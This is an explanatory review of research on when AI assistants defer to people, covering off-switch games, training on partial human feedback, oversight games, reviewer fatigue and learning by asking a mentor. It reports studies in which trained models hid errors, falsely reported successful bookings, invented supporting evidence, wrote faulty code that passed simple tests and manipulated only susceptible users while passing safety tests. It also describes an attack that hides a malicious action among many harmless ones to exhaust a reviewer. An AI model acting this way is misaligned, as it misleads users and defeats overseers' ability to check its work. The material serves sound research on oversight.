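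An assistant may have to interfere with what a person sees because it has no other way to convey what it knows. Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of a software package and sees a list of those on offer. The assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of her system. If it cannot speak to her, its best move is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. Each deletion on its own removes information, but if she knows the assistant's policy, the shortened list is more informative than the full one because everything left on it works. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies for the person and the assistant in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even when individual actions have to. The assistant also doesn't need to interfere for this reason if it has no private information or can tell her all of it.

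Their next reason is more troubling, because the assistant deceives a person to learn what she prefers. She is choosing between two computers in a cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, and she cares much more about that difference. If she simply picks what she likes best, the assistant's best response is to make one of the two machines look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. The incentive to deceive her disappears if she can state her preference directly, or if she uses her choice as a code for it, which few people would think of doing.

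Finally, the assistant may simplify a choice for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a person must pick one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can give her a manual page showing which setting is right and how much it is worth, or a summary showing only which is right. Her errors follow the logistic model with β = 1. With the summary, she weighs an expected 4 against 0 and picks correctly 98% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. With the manual page, she is nearly always right when 7 is at stake but only 73% of the time when 1 is, for an expected value of 3.86. The assistant therefore gives her the summary, though the gain is small and depends on that model of error.

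Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shop with five products. The value of each product is the sum of two attributes. The person sees one of them, and the assistant sees the other for some products and can hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five. When she chose well, it hid fewer, because hiding a product wasted what only she knew about it. An assistant with no private information did best when it hid nothing.

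In the case with four hidden products, the assistant never overrules the person's final choice, but it leaves her only one product to choose. A deference rule that gives the human the last word doesn't prevent this.

Emmons and colleagues mostly avoid calling this interference "deception." A person who knows how the assistant behaves can allow for what it hides, so the interference makes her less certain but not systematically wrong. Few users know their assistant's behavior that well. The paper points out that assistants already search the web and return only a summary, and users cannot see what the summary leaves out.

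### Feedback from people who see part of the work

The assistants discussed so far share the person's payoff. Developers don't know how to give a real system that payoff directly, so they train it partly on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict which they prefer, and the system is then trained to behave in ways that model scores highly.

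*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when human evaluators see only part of an AI's behaviour. It models an evaluator who forms a belief about what happened from what she sees and then, apart from random errors, prefers the sample with the higher expected value. Standard training assumes she saw everything, so given unlimited comparisons, it learns how good the behaviour looks to her instead of how good it is.

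In their first example an agent installs a driver and then, optionally, a larger package. The driver alone is worth 1. If the package also installs, the total is 11, and if it visibly fails, the total is -4. The agent can suppress error messages, and a concealed failure is worth a further r less, because she minds the concealment. She reads only the log. A log that reports the driver and nothing else could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure, and she gives the second explanation a probability q. She therefore values this log at 1 - q(5 + r). Hiding a failure looks better to her than showing it if this is more than -4, which means that

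q < 5/(5 + r)

She has to be more suspicious to prevent concealment if she minds it less. Training rewards concealment whenever she thinks it less than 50% likely if r is 5, and whenever she thinks it less than 83% likely if r is 1.

Suspicion also distorts training. If the package has less than a one in three chance of installing, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But an evaluator whose q is above the limit reads an honest agent's silent log as a likely cover-up. Training then teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway and leave any failure visible, because the evaluator rates a visible failure above a silent log.

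Lang and colleagues describe two faults. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its work look better than it is to get better ratings. In overjustification, it gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that at least one must occur whenever what the human sees depends only on what happened and training on the human's feedback favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one.

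### Why frequent asking proves little

An assistant that seeks approval has a strong incentive to ask the human. Suppose Rob can make a hotel sound better than it is, and Alice believes him. If the hotel seems 20 better than it is, she approves every booking with U above -20. The following results for case A are a simple extension of the hotel example.

| How much better the hotel seems | How often Alice approves | Expected utility for Alice |
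|---|---|---|
| 0 (an honest description) | 60% | 18 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 40 | 100% | 10 |

If Rob's payoff is Alice's utility, Rob describes the hotel honestly. If Rob's reward is her approval, it exaggerates by 40. It then asks before every booking and would obey any refusal, but Alice never refuses. She ends up with 10, the same as if Rob had booked without asking.

The second Rob looks more deferential by the usual measures. It asks even when the first would act alone, as in case B with an Alice who errs 2% of the time, because it is rewarded only when she approves. It also has no motive to disable an off switch that it can talk her out of pressing. A log of proposals and approvals would look like perfect oversight. The two Robs differ in whether Alice's answer still depends on U, and the only way to check that is to compare the bookings she approved with how they turned out.

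Omission alone doesn't separate the helpful assistant that deletes incompatible software from a list from the one that deletes a building site from a description either. They differ because the full list would have led the human to a worse choice, while the full description would have led to a better one.

### Experiments on misled users

In 2024 two groups showed that ordinary training on feedback can produce the second kind of assistant. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results, with a bonus for being right. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

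After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but hardly any more of it was correct. In one version of the reading task, the readers' error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Without being asked to, the models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. For the programs, though, the training reward was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human judgement.

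*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report a successful booking or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

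In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users were open to such influence, it learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Someone who tested that model on ordinary users would have found little wrong. It also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

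The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training on such feedback does, not how common such feedback is. A successor, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), varied the share of biased users. It generated about 20,000 conversations from 50 scenarios, such as a patient tempted to return to drinking, and used the satisfaction of simulated users as the reward. It concluded that LLMs deceive unintentionally.

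Even an assistant with no motive to mislead can change how a person answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice could not count as sensible delegation. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

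| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| Wrong advice prepared in advance | 44% | 3% |
| Confidence ratings added: no money / money at stake | 17% / 21% | 1% / 2% |
| Reminder of the stakes before each question | 32% / 41% | 2% / 8% |
| AI advice shown without a request | 35% / 39% | 1% / 7% |

In the experiment with confidence ratings and no money at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less and raised accuracy with the AI to 17%, but hardly affected their willingness to say they didn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues relate this to experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate and more confident, even with incentives to be right.

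The study is weak evidence of how often advice is wrong in practice, since several newer models answered most of the film questions correctly. It matters here because the off-switch game lets the person answer only "yes" or "no". "I don't know" would be a valuable third answer, because Rob would learn that her approval carries no information and that it should look further or wait. People seem to stop giving that answer once an assistant has told them what it thinks, as Rob does when it makes a proposal.

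### Deception by third parties

Alice may also be misled by someone else, such as a hotel that buys fake reviews or a fraudster who asks for a deposit. Suppose that Rob's belief about the value of paying a deposit is uniform between -60 and 40. Left alone, Rob would refuse to pay. An undeceived Alice would approve only good payments, so deferring to her would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. If fraudsters talk her into a bad payment with probability d, deferring is worth

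8 - 0.6 × 30 × d = 8 - 18d

and Rob does better to refuse without asking once d is above 44%.

This differs from a 44% chance of carelessness in two ways. Asking again doesn't help, because she still believes the same story. And the fraudster can choose the occasion, so Rob can infer little about d from her record on ordinary bookings. An assistant that overrules her here may save her money, but a badly calibrated assistant would also conclude that she had been deceived whenever she disagreed with it. If Rob has evidence of fraud, showing it to her first protects her money and still lets her veto the decision.

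Third parties can also manipulate the assistant. Williams and colleagues note that some users may give feedback strategically to make a system behave harmfully. If the system later misled other people, strangers would be deceiving them through an assistant they trust.

### What the remedies need

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can always defer if it can tell the person everything it has observed. In the file example, this raises the payoff to the full 2. The result requires a person who can take in all of that information at no cost. A person can't do this when the assistant has read a thousand pages, and in case B even a cost of 0.5 removes the entire incentive. The assistant must also be honest, which the model guarantees through the shared payoff but training on approval does not.

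Better explanations are an easier substitute. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI's answers were right and gave them a stake in judging correctly. It measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was very high when explanations argued only for the answer and lowest when they gave points for and against it. However, someone has to make the assistant argue against its own proposal, and a system trained on approval learns to argue for it instead.

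An independent source, such as a review site that Rob doesn't control, makes Alice less dependent on Rob's account, but it may not be enough to make Rob honest. If Alice checks some descriptions and only corrects for any exaggeration, an approval-seeking Rob still loses nothing by exaggerating. Suppose instead that she checks a fraction k of the descriptions and rejects any booking whose description she finds inflated. Exaggerating by 40 then earns approval with probability 1 - k, against 60% for honesty, so she has to check more than 40% of the proposals to make honesty the better policy. The source must also be accurate and free of Rob's own errors. A second AI system trained on the same data, or a site full of the fake reviews that Rob has already read, would confirm those errors.

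Developers can also change the training to account for what the evaluator can and cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that does this, and it found the best policy in three of four small test cases where standard RLHF went wrong. The method requires knowing what the evaluator believes when she sees a given log, though small errors about her beliefs do only limited damage if her feedback is otherwise informative enough. Sometimes it isn't informative enough, as when a successful installation looks the same to her with and without suppressed error messages. No amount of feedback can then show how she would rate the two separately, and the system may still learn to hide errors.

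Williams and colleagues tried two changes to the training to reduce the harmful behaviour. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove manipulative conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

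## What changes when people choose how closely to pay attention?

Even if Alice is reachable and has all the facts, she may not read what Rob sends her. With 30 proposals on her phone, she may just approve them all. She decides whether to read a proposal carefully, and her decision depends on how often Rob asks and what she takes a question to mean. The earlier cases assumed instead that her answers followed a fixed pattern, which Rob could only estimate.

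### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models attention as a choice the person makes at every step. A fixed, already trained system proposes an action, and the assistant either plays (carries out the action) or asks. At the same moment, the person either trusts or oversees. She can change or stop the action only if the assistant asks and she oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead, even if the assistant asked.

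The person cannot stop an assistant that plays, because Overman and Bayati want to study why an assistant would submit to oversight voluntarily. They recover the original off-switch game, which assumes that the person is paying attention, as a special case with a single decision, where she always oversees and can only allow the action or shut the system down.

The hotel example shows what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose that in case A, Alice answers correctly whenever she oversees, and that asking and overseeing each cost 3. She pays for overseeing even if Rob doesn't ask, because she has set the time aside. The expected payoffs, which Rob and Alice share, are then:

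| | Alice trusts | Alice oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Rob plays | 10 | 7 |
| Rob asks | 7 | 12 |

They do best if Rob asks and Alice oversees. But if Alice usually trusts, Rob loses 3 by asking, and if Rob usually plays, Alice loses 3 by overseeing. Playing and trusting is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They can also get stuck with too much oversight. If asking and overseeing each reduce the payoff by 5, doing both yields 8, less than the 10 from doing neither, but the payoff would fall to 5 if only one of them stopped.

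### What the theorems guarantee

Overman and Bayati's main results concern Markov potential games. In a Markov game, players act repeatedly, and their actions affect which situation they face next. It is a potential game if a single function of all the players' strategies, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's expected payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. When one player alone changes strategy to raise their own payoff, the potential rises too, and simple learning methods bring the players close to a Nash equilibrium even if each learns separately. Games with a shared payoff are the simplest example.

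In a Markov potential game, each player's expected payoff is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other player does. The first theorem assumes that the person's remainder doesn't fall when the assistant switches from asking to playing. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden condition. Roughly, it means the person gets no private benefit from being asked.

By Theorem 1, if both assumptions hold and the assistant does at least as well by playing as by asking in some situation, switching to playing doesn't make the person worse off. The assistant's remainder depends only on the person's strategy, which hasn't changed, so the potential can't fall if the assistant's payoff doesn't. The person's payoff changes by the change in the potential plus the change in her remainder, and neither is negative.

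The theorem's guarantee is limited because it holds the person's strategy fixed. If Alice trusts Rob, Rob raises the shared payoff from 7 to 10 by no longer asking, as the theorem predicts. But the payoff could have been 12 if she had paid attention.

Theorem 2 assumes that the players share a payoff made up of a penalty for each unsafe action and a cost for each act of asking or overseeing. It also assumes that at least one pair of strategies never leads to an unsafe action. Such safe pairs incur no penalties, so the one with the lowest expected oversight cost has the highest payoff among them. That pair is therefore an equilibrium in the restricted sense that neither player alone can reduce the cost further without giving up safety.

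The theorem shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that two learners will find it. It also requires designers to list the unsafe actions for every situation in advance, whereas the assistant in the off-switch game defers because it doesn't know which actions the person would call bad.

### Learning when to ask and when to look

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on its route without retraining it. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but had no information about where the goal was, and it corrected the agent by picking a random safe move. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

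The two players learned separately from the shared payoff. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while asking and overseeing both fell from about 50% of steps to 28%. The agent still reached the goal. An overseer who knows much less than the agent can therefore still be useful, if she recognises the danger.

In a second version, each player was penalized only for its own actions, 0.05 for asking and 0.5 for overseeing. The agent learned to ask in about 40% of steps and the overseer learned to look in about 32%, so the overseer wasn't looking for at least a fifth of the questions. There were still no unsafe moves, but the theory gives little reason to expect that. Overman and Bayati prove that with private costs of up to κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 - γ) when the assistant switches to playing, where γ is the discount factor.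 With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 200, four times the penalty for stepping into lava.

The larger experiment used 144 office and household tasks from ToolEmu, a test set for assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one task, a user asks for party guests to get access to a smart lock, but doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned the roles of assistant and overseer, with a penalty of 3 each time the assistant asked a question or the overseer looked.

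Across ten training runs, the assistant learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and the overseer to look at 99.8%. At safe steps, they did so only 3.9% and 2.7% of the time. Before training, each already did so at about 85% of risky steps and 40 to 50% of safe ones, so much of what they learned was not to ask or look when a step was safe.

For the smart lock, never asking is worth -32 and always asking is worth about -18. Overman and Bayati give +21 for asking only at the two unclear steps, but that figure leaves out the penalty for asking. Subtracting the penalty gives about +10.5, which is still far better than either extreme.

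The experiments leave out much of what makes human attention unreliable. The overseer was a language model that learned from the same penalties as the assistant, and looking at a risky step always averted the danger. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. Both players also saw the same description of each step, whereas an assistant often asks because it has noticed something the person hasn't.

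### When a question works as a warning

In Tong's (2026) *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, only the person knows her preferences, and only the assistant knows how good its proposal is. A contextual bandit is a series of decisions in which an action doesn't affect which situation comes up next, though the players can still learn from it.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. With a damaged bracket, the stack has a 70% chance of toppling, which is worth -1,000 to the operator, and the item has a 20% chance of falling, which is worth -700. The remaining 10% is an ordinary grab worth 0, so the expected value is -840. With a sound bracket, the grab would be worth +430.

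The operator can't read the sensors and puts the chance of danger at 30%. To her the grasp is worth

0.7 × 430 - 0.3 × 840 = +49

so she lets it go ahead. Overseeing is free in this example, but it gives her only the power to stop the grasp. It doesn't show her the bracket, so she sees no reason to use that power. A question costs 100. The robot expects that she would trust it anyway, which would turn -840 into -940, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls. Both players have acted sensibly given what they expect from each other.

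Now suppose they both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected danger. The question itself then tells the operator that the grasp is worth -840, and she stops it. The robot isn't sure that she has the preferences described above. It gives a 50% chance to an operator who would want the grasp even with a damaged bracket. In a dangerous situation, asking therefore saves 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average and costs 100. Since danger has a probability of 30%, the expected gain over never asking is

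0.3 × (420 - 100) = 96

If the question works as a warning, the operator's initial estimate of the danger no longer affects whether the robot should ask. The robot should ask whenever the chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grasp exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. If she ignores what the question implies, she will intervene only if she also estimates the danger at more than 430/1,270, or about 34%. Her estimate is 30%, so she will not intervene.

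The warning works only because the robot stays silent when the bracket is sound. If it asked before every grasp, a question would leave her estimate at 30%, she would trust as before, and each question would waste 100. So a cautious designer who makes an assistant ask more often can make each question less useful. Tong recommends making questions either credible or rare enough to be informative.

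### Learning over repeated rounds

An operator who at first ignores what a question implies may learn from experience if the robot keeps grasping, because she sees the results and revises her estimate. In the warehouse, one dangerous grasp is enough to teach her, but she usually learns through an accident. A toppled stack or a dropped item never happens with a sound bracket. Even an ordinary pick is twice as likely with a damaged bracket, so seeing one raises her estimate that the bracket is damaged from 30% to 46%.

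Subtler faults take longer to notice. Tong proves that the expected number of rounds before the operator intervenes is at least L/η, and close to L/η when L is large. L is the distance, in log-odds, between the operator's current estimate of the probability of a fault and the level at which she would intervene. η is the average evidence per round, measured as the logarithm of how much more likely the result is with the fault than without it. An operator who starts at 5%, intervenes above 34% and gets evidence of 0.1 per round would need at least 22 rounds on average.

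The robot can speed this up by asking. Tong considers an operator who decides whether to intervene before she sees the question, but takes it into account from the next round. If she knows that the robot asks only about danger, the first question comes too late to stop that grasp but prevents the later ones. Asking every time is then better for the robot than never asking if the chance that she would want dangerous grasps stopped exceeds the earlier 12% divided by γ, the weight on the next round. This threshold is about 13% when γ is 0.9. Tong doesn't work out the best way to combine asking with learning from accidents.

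### Reviewers who get tired

Frequent questions may also wear out the person who answers them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the review of 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. An AI guard scored each action's risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until it reached a fixed number of reviews, its capacity. Each review after that made it 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%.

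| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in each case, because reviewing harmless actions left less attention for the dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The reviewer in the model also never rests. The percentages also depend on a guard that judged these deliberately difficult actions poorly.

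An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the guard sent them 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent them 26%, the attack didn't work at all until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more activity than people can review. Long before anything visibly goes wrong, reviewers may start to trust the output too much, approve requests by reflex, and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

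### Many assistants in one queue

A person who never tires can still fall behind. Suppose several assistants send questions to Alice at random moments, and she answers them in order. Her answering times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes, so she can handle 12 questions an hour. In this standard queue model, the average time from sending a question to getting the answer is 1/(12 - λ) hours, where λ is the average number of questions sent per hour.

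| Questions per hour | Share of Alice's time spent answering | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes |

If bookings lose 5% of their value per hour, as before, deferring in case B is worthwhile only if the average wait is below about 14.6 minutes. Alice's average wait reaches that limit at about 7.9 questions an hour, when she still has a third of her time free. In case A, deferring is worthwhile up to about 11.9 questions an hour. If each assistant sends a question every two hours on average, adding a sixteenth assistant pushes the wait past the limit for case B.

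Each assistant compares its own wait with its own gain and ignores the delay it causes for the others. If there are enough bookings like case B, assistants will keep adding questions until the rate reaches 7.9 an hour, where deferring is no better than acting alone. Alice then spends most of her time answering questions that on average gain her nothing. If a scheduler capped the rate at about 5 an hour, each question would gain about 0.2, for a total of about 1 per hour. An assistant that completely shares a person's goals would take into account the delay it causes, but it would have to know what the others were doing.

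Waiting time depends on how much answering times vary, as well as on their average. *Queue & AI* (2026) models workers who do some tasks themselves and check AI drafts of others, and points out that handing tasks to AI also changes how much the time per task varies. Suppose Alice gets 6 questions an hour, of which 90% take her one minute and 10% take 41 minutes. The average is still five minutes, but by the standard queueing formula, the average wait rises from 10 minutes to about 22, because quick questions get stuck behind slow ones.

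In *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, Besanson (2026) applies queueing theory to a team of reviewers. Besanson argues that human review is too slow to count as oversight if the expected wait is longer than the period in which someone can still undo the action. The operator must then make a change, such as adding reviewers or blocking such actions outright. If nobody can answer in time, the system refuses the action. In one example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for approval.

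But an average wait within the limit isn't enough. With 6 questions an hour, Alice's average wait is exactly ten minutes, but 37% of answers take longer, so the system would refuse those orders without a decision from her. With 11 an hour, it would refuse 85%. These figures assume expired orders stay in the queue. If the system removes them, later orders get through faster.

### Assistants that defer alone but not together

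Assistants can also affect each other through their actions. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two assistants each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign, scrap it, or let the same manager decide. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each assistant expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's -0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but chooses with logistic errors (β = 1).

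Scrapping a campaign is never the best choice here. If the other campaign is off, each assistant defers, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48. When both campaigns are active, the assistants expect the following payoffs, with the first assistant's listed first:

| | Second assistant launches | Second assistant waits |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant launches | -0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
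| First assistant waits | -0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first assistant does better to launch whatever the second does, and the second then does better to launch too. Each expects less from both launching than from both waiting. But if one waits, the manager might run only the other's campaign, which the waiting assistant expects to lose money. This risk exists only because the manager makes mistakes. If she always chose the best option, waiting would never be worse than launching or scrapping, however the campaigns interacted.

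Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the values of the actions add up. A group of any size then defers exactly when each member would defer alone, because the others' contribution is the same whether that member acts, waits or switches off. If the actions interact, an assistant has to consider its marginal contribution, which is the joint value minus the value of the other action alone. When the other assistant acts, the first defers only if its marginal contribution passes the test for a single assistant, which for normal beliefs is the σ²/2β threshold.

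For the first campaign, the marginal contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The threshold is 0.16, so the assistant launches. A smaller interaction can be enough to make an assistant act if it is already close to its threshold. With σ and β at 1, an assistant that expects 0.4 from its action defers when it has only that action to consider, but acts if running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case a knife-edge, though this assistant would still defer with any bonus up to 0.1.

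Hotel bookings for separate trips seem to meet the condition when the person answers everyone at once, as the theorem assumes, because the value of one booking doesn't depend on the other. But if two assistants wait in the same queue, each one's question delays the other's answer, so their choices affect each other even though the trips are unrelated.

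## How many answers do the guarantees for learning by asking require?

The incentive to defer measures what one answer is worth. Other results concern how many answers an agent needs over a long run. The agent makes many decisions, some of them irreversible, and can ask a mentor what to do. The mentor may be a person or a program that designers already know is safe.

Trial and error can't replace the mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result by trying them. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone resets it from time to time.

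### Regret

In most of these papers, an agent's regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned minus the total the agent earned. If regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, the agent's average shortfall per step never shrinks. The aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T. For example, if regret equals √T, it rises from 10 after 100 steps to 1,000 after a million, but the average per step falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of questions should also be sublinear, so that the agent needs the mentor in an ever smaller share of steps.

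Low average regret isn't enough when a single mistake can be catastrophic. An extra 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step makes catastrophe almost certain over 10,000 steps, since the chance of avoiding it is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore sets a stricter goal. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it throughout. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and this total must approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

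### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In the 2024 model, each situation is a list of n numbers, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the centre. The agent either acts or asks, and if it asks, it defers by doing what the mentor would do. It never sees the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

The agent can reuse answers because of an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, copying the mentor's answer from an earlier situation increases the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. If L is 1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, the risk rises by at most one percentage point.

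This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks a sublinear number of questions can face problems in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. In their construction, with numbers added for illustration, situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and L is 1. The range has 10,000 sections, and in each one a coin toss determines which of two actions is right, so an answer about one section does not help the agent with the others. The wrong action's risk rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which leaves it a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

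The agent can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the candidate policies can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Rules like "book any hotel below a certain price" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule accepts the more expensive of two hotels and rejects the cheaper one. The positive result assumes that the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, that this family has a finite VC dimension, and that situations don't cluster too tightly. The last assumption is unnecessary under a stricter measure of simplicity.

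The agent then asks for two reasons:

- **Random checks.** At random moments, it asks what the mentor would do and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree.
- **Unfamiliar situations.** Before it acts on a policy's advice, it looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that is too far away, it asks.

Suppose Rob is about to book a hotel in a city centre, but every hotel Alice has told it to book has been a country inn. Rob asks her first.

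The proof multiplies the number of mistakes, which random checks limit, by the loss from each mistake, which the familiarity test limits to L times the distance it allows. A shorter distance reduces the loss from each mistake, but the agent needs more answers to cover the situations it may meet. Apart from constants and logarithms, the best balance in the 2024 paper gives a regret of T^(-1/(2n+1)) and requires T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. With n = 1, regret shrinks as T^(-1/3) and the number of questions grows as T^(5/6).

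### Actions with lasting effects

The 2024 paper compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. It therefore compares an agent that has walked into a trap with a mentor in the same trap, which is too lenient if the mentor would have stayed out. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows her own path. It counts ordinary rewards as well as catastrophes.

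The proof has three parts. It begins with a standard algorithm that receives the right answer after every step, and replaces this feedback with k random checks on average. The bound on mistakes is then T/k times the original algorithm's bound for k steps. The second part adds the familiarity test, which limits the loss from each mistake to L times the allowed distance. The third part shows that an agent that stays close enough to the mentor's choices also stays close to her path. A mistake slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next, and a change of path can lose at most one unit of reward in each remaining step. The overall regret is therefore at most about T times the total loss from the second part. That total shrinks as T grows, so the regret is sublinear.

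Both regret and questions then grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The following table shows the share of steps with a random check, which is T^(-1/(2n+2)).

| Numbers that describe a situation (n) | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 43% |

The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls as the run gets longer, but when ten numbers describe each situation, it still asks on nearly half of 100 million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n, the number of values describing a situation, is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting exactly when a situation is too unfamiliar to handle without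 help.

The learner also asks questions about unfamiliar situations, but the number of these questions grows more slowly than the number of random checks, as T^(n/(n+1)). With n = 1 and T = 1 million steps, there are about 31,600 random checks and on the order of 1,000 such questions.

### Agents that can outdo their mentor

These agents learn only from the mentor, so they are guaranteed only to do nearly as well as she does. An agent that also learns from rewards may do better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) first shows that letting such an agent explore alone is dangerous. To be sure of eventually acting optimally in any computable environment, the agent has to keep trying everything. Unless near-perfect rewards are available forever, it will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to do so.

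Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It assigns probabilities to possible worlds and to possible mentor policies, and estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it does what seems best. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

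In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred in about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own. Like the overseer in the lava experiment, this mentor was useful without being good at the task. But Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because it may still walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

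Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that collects the most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 99%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It defers to a mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

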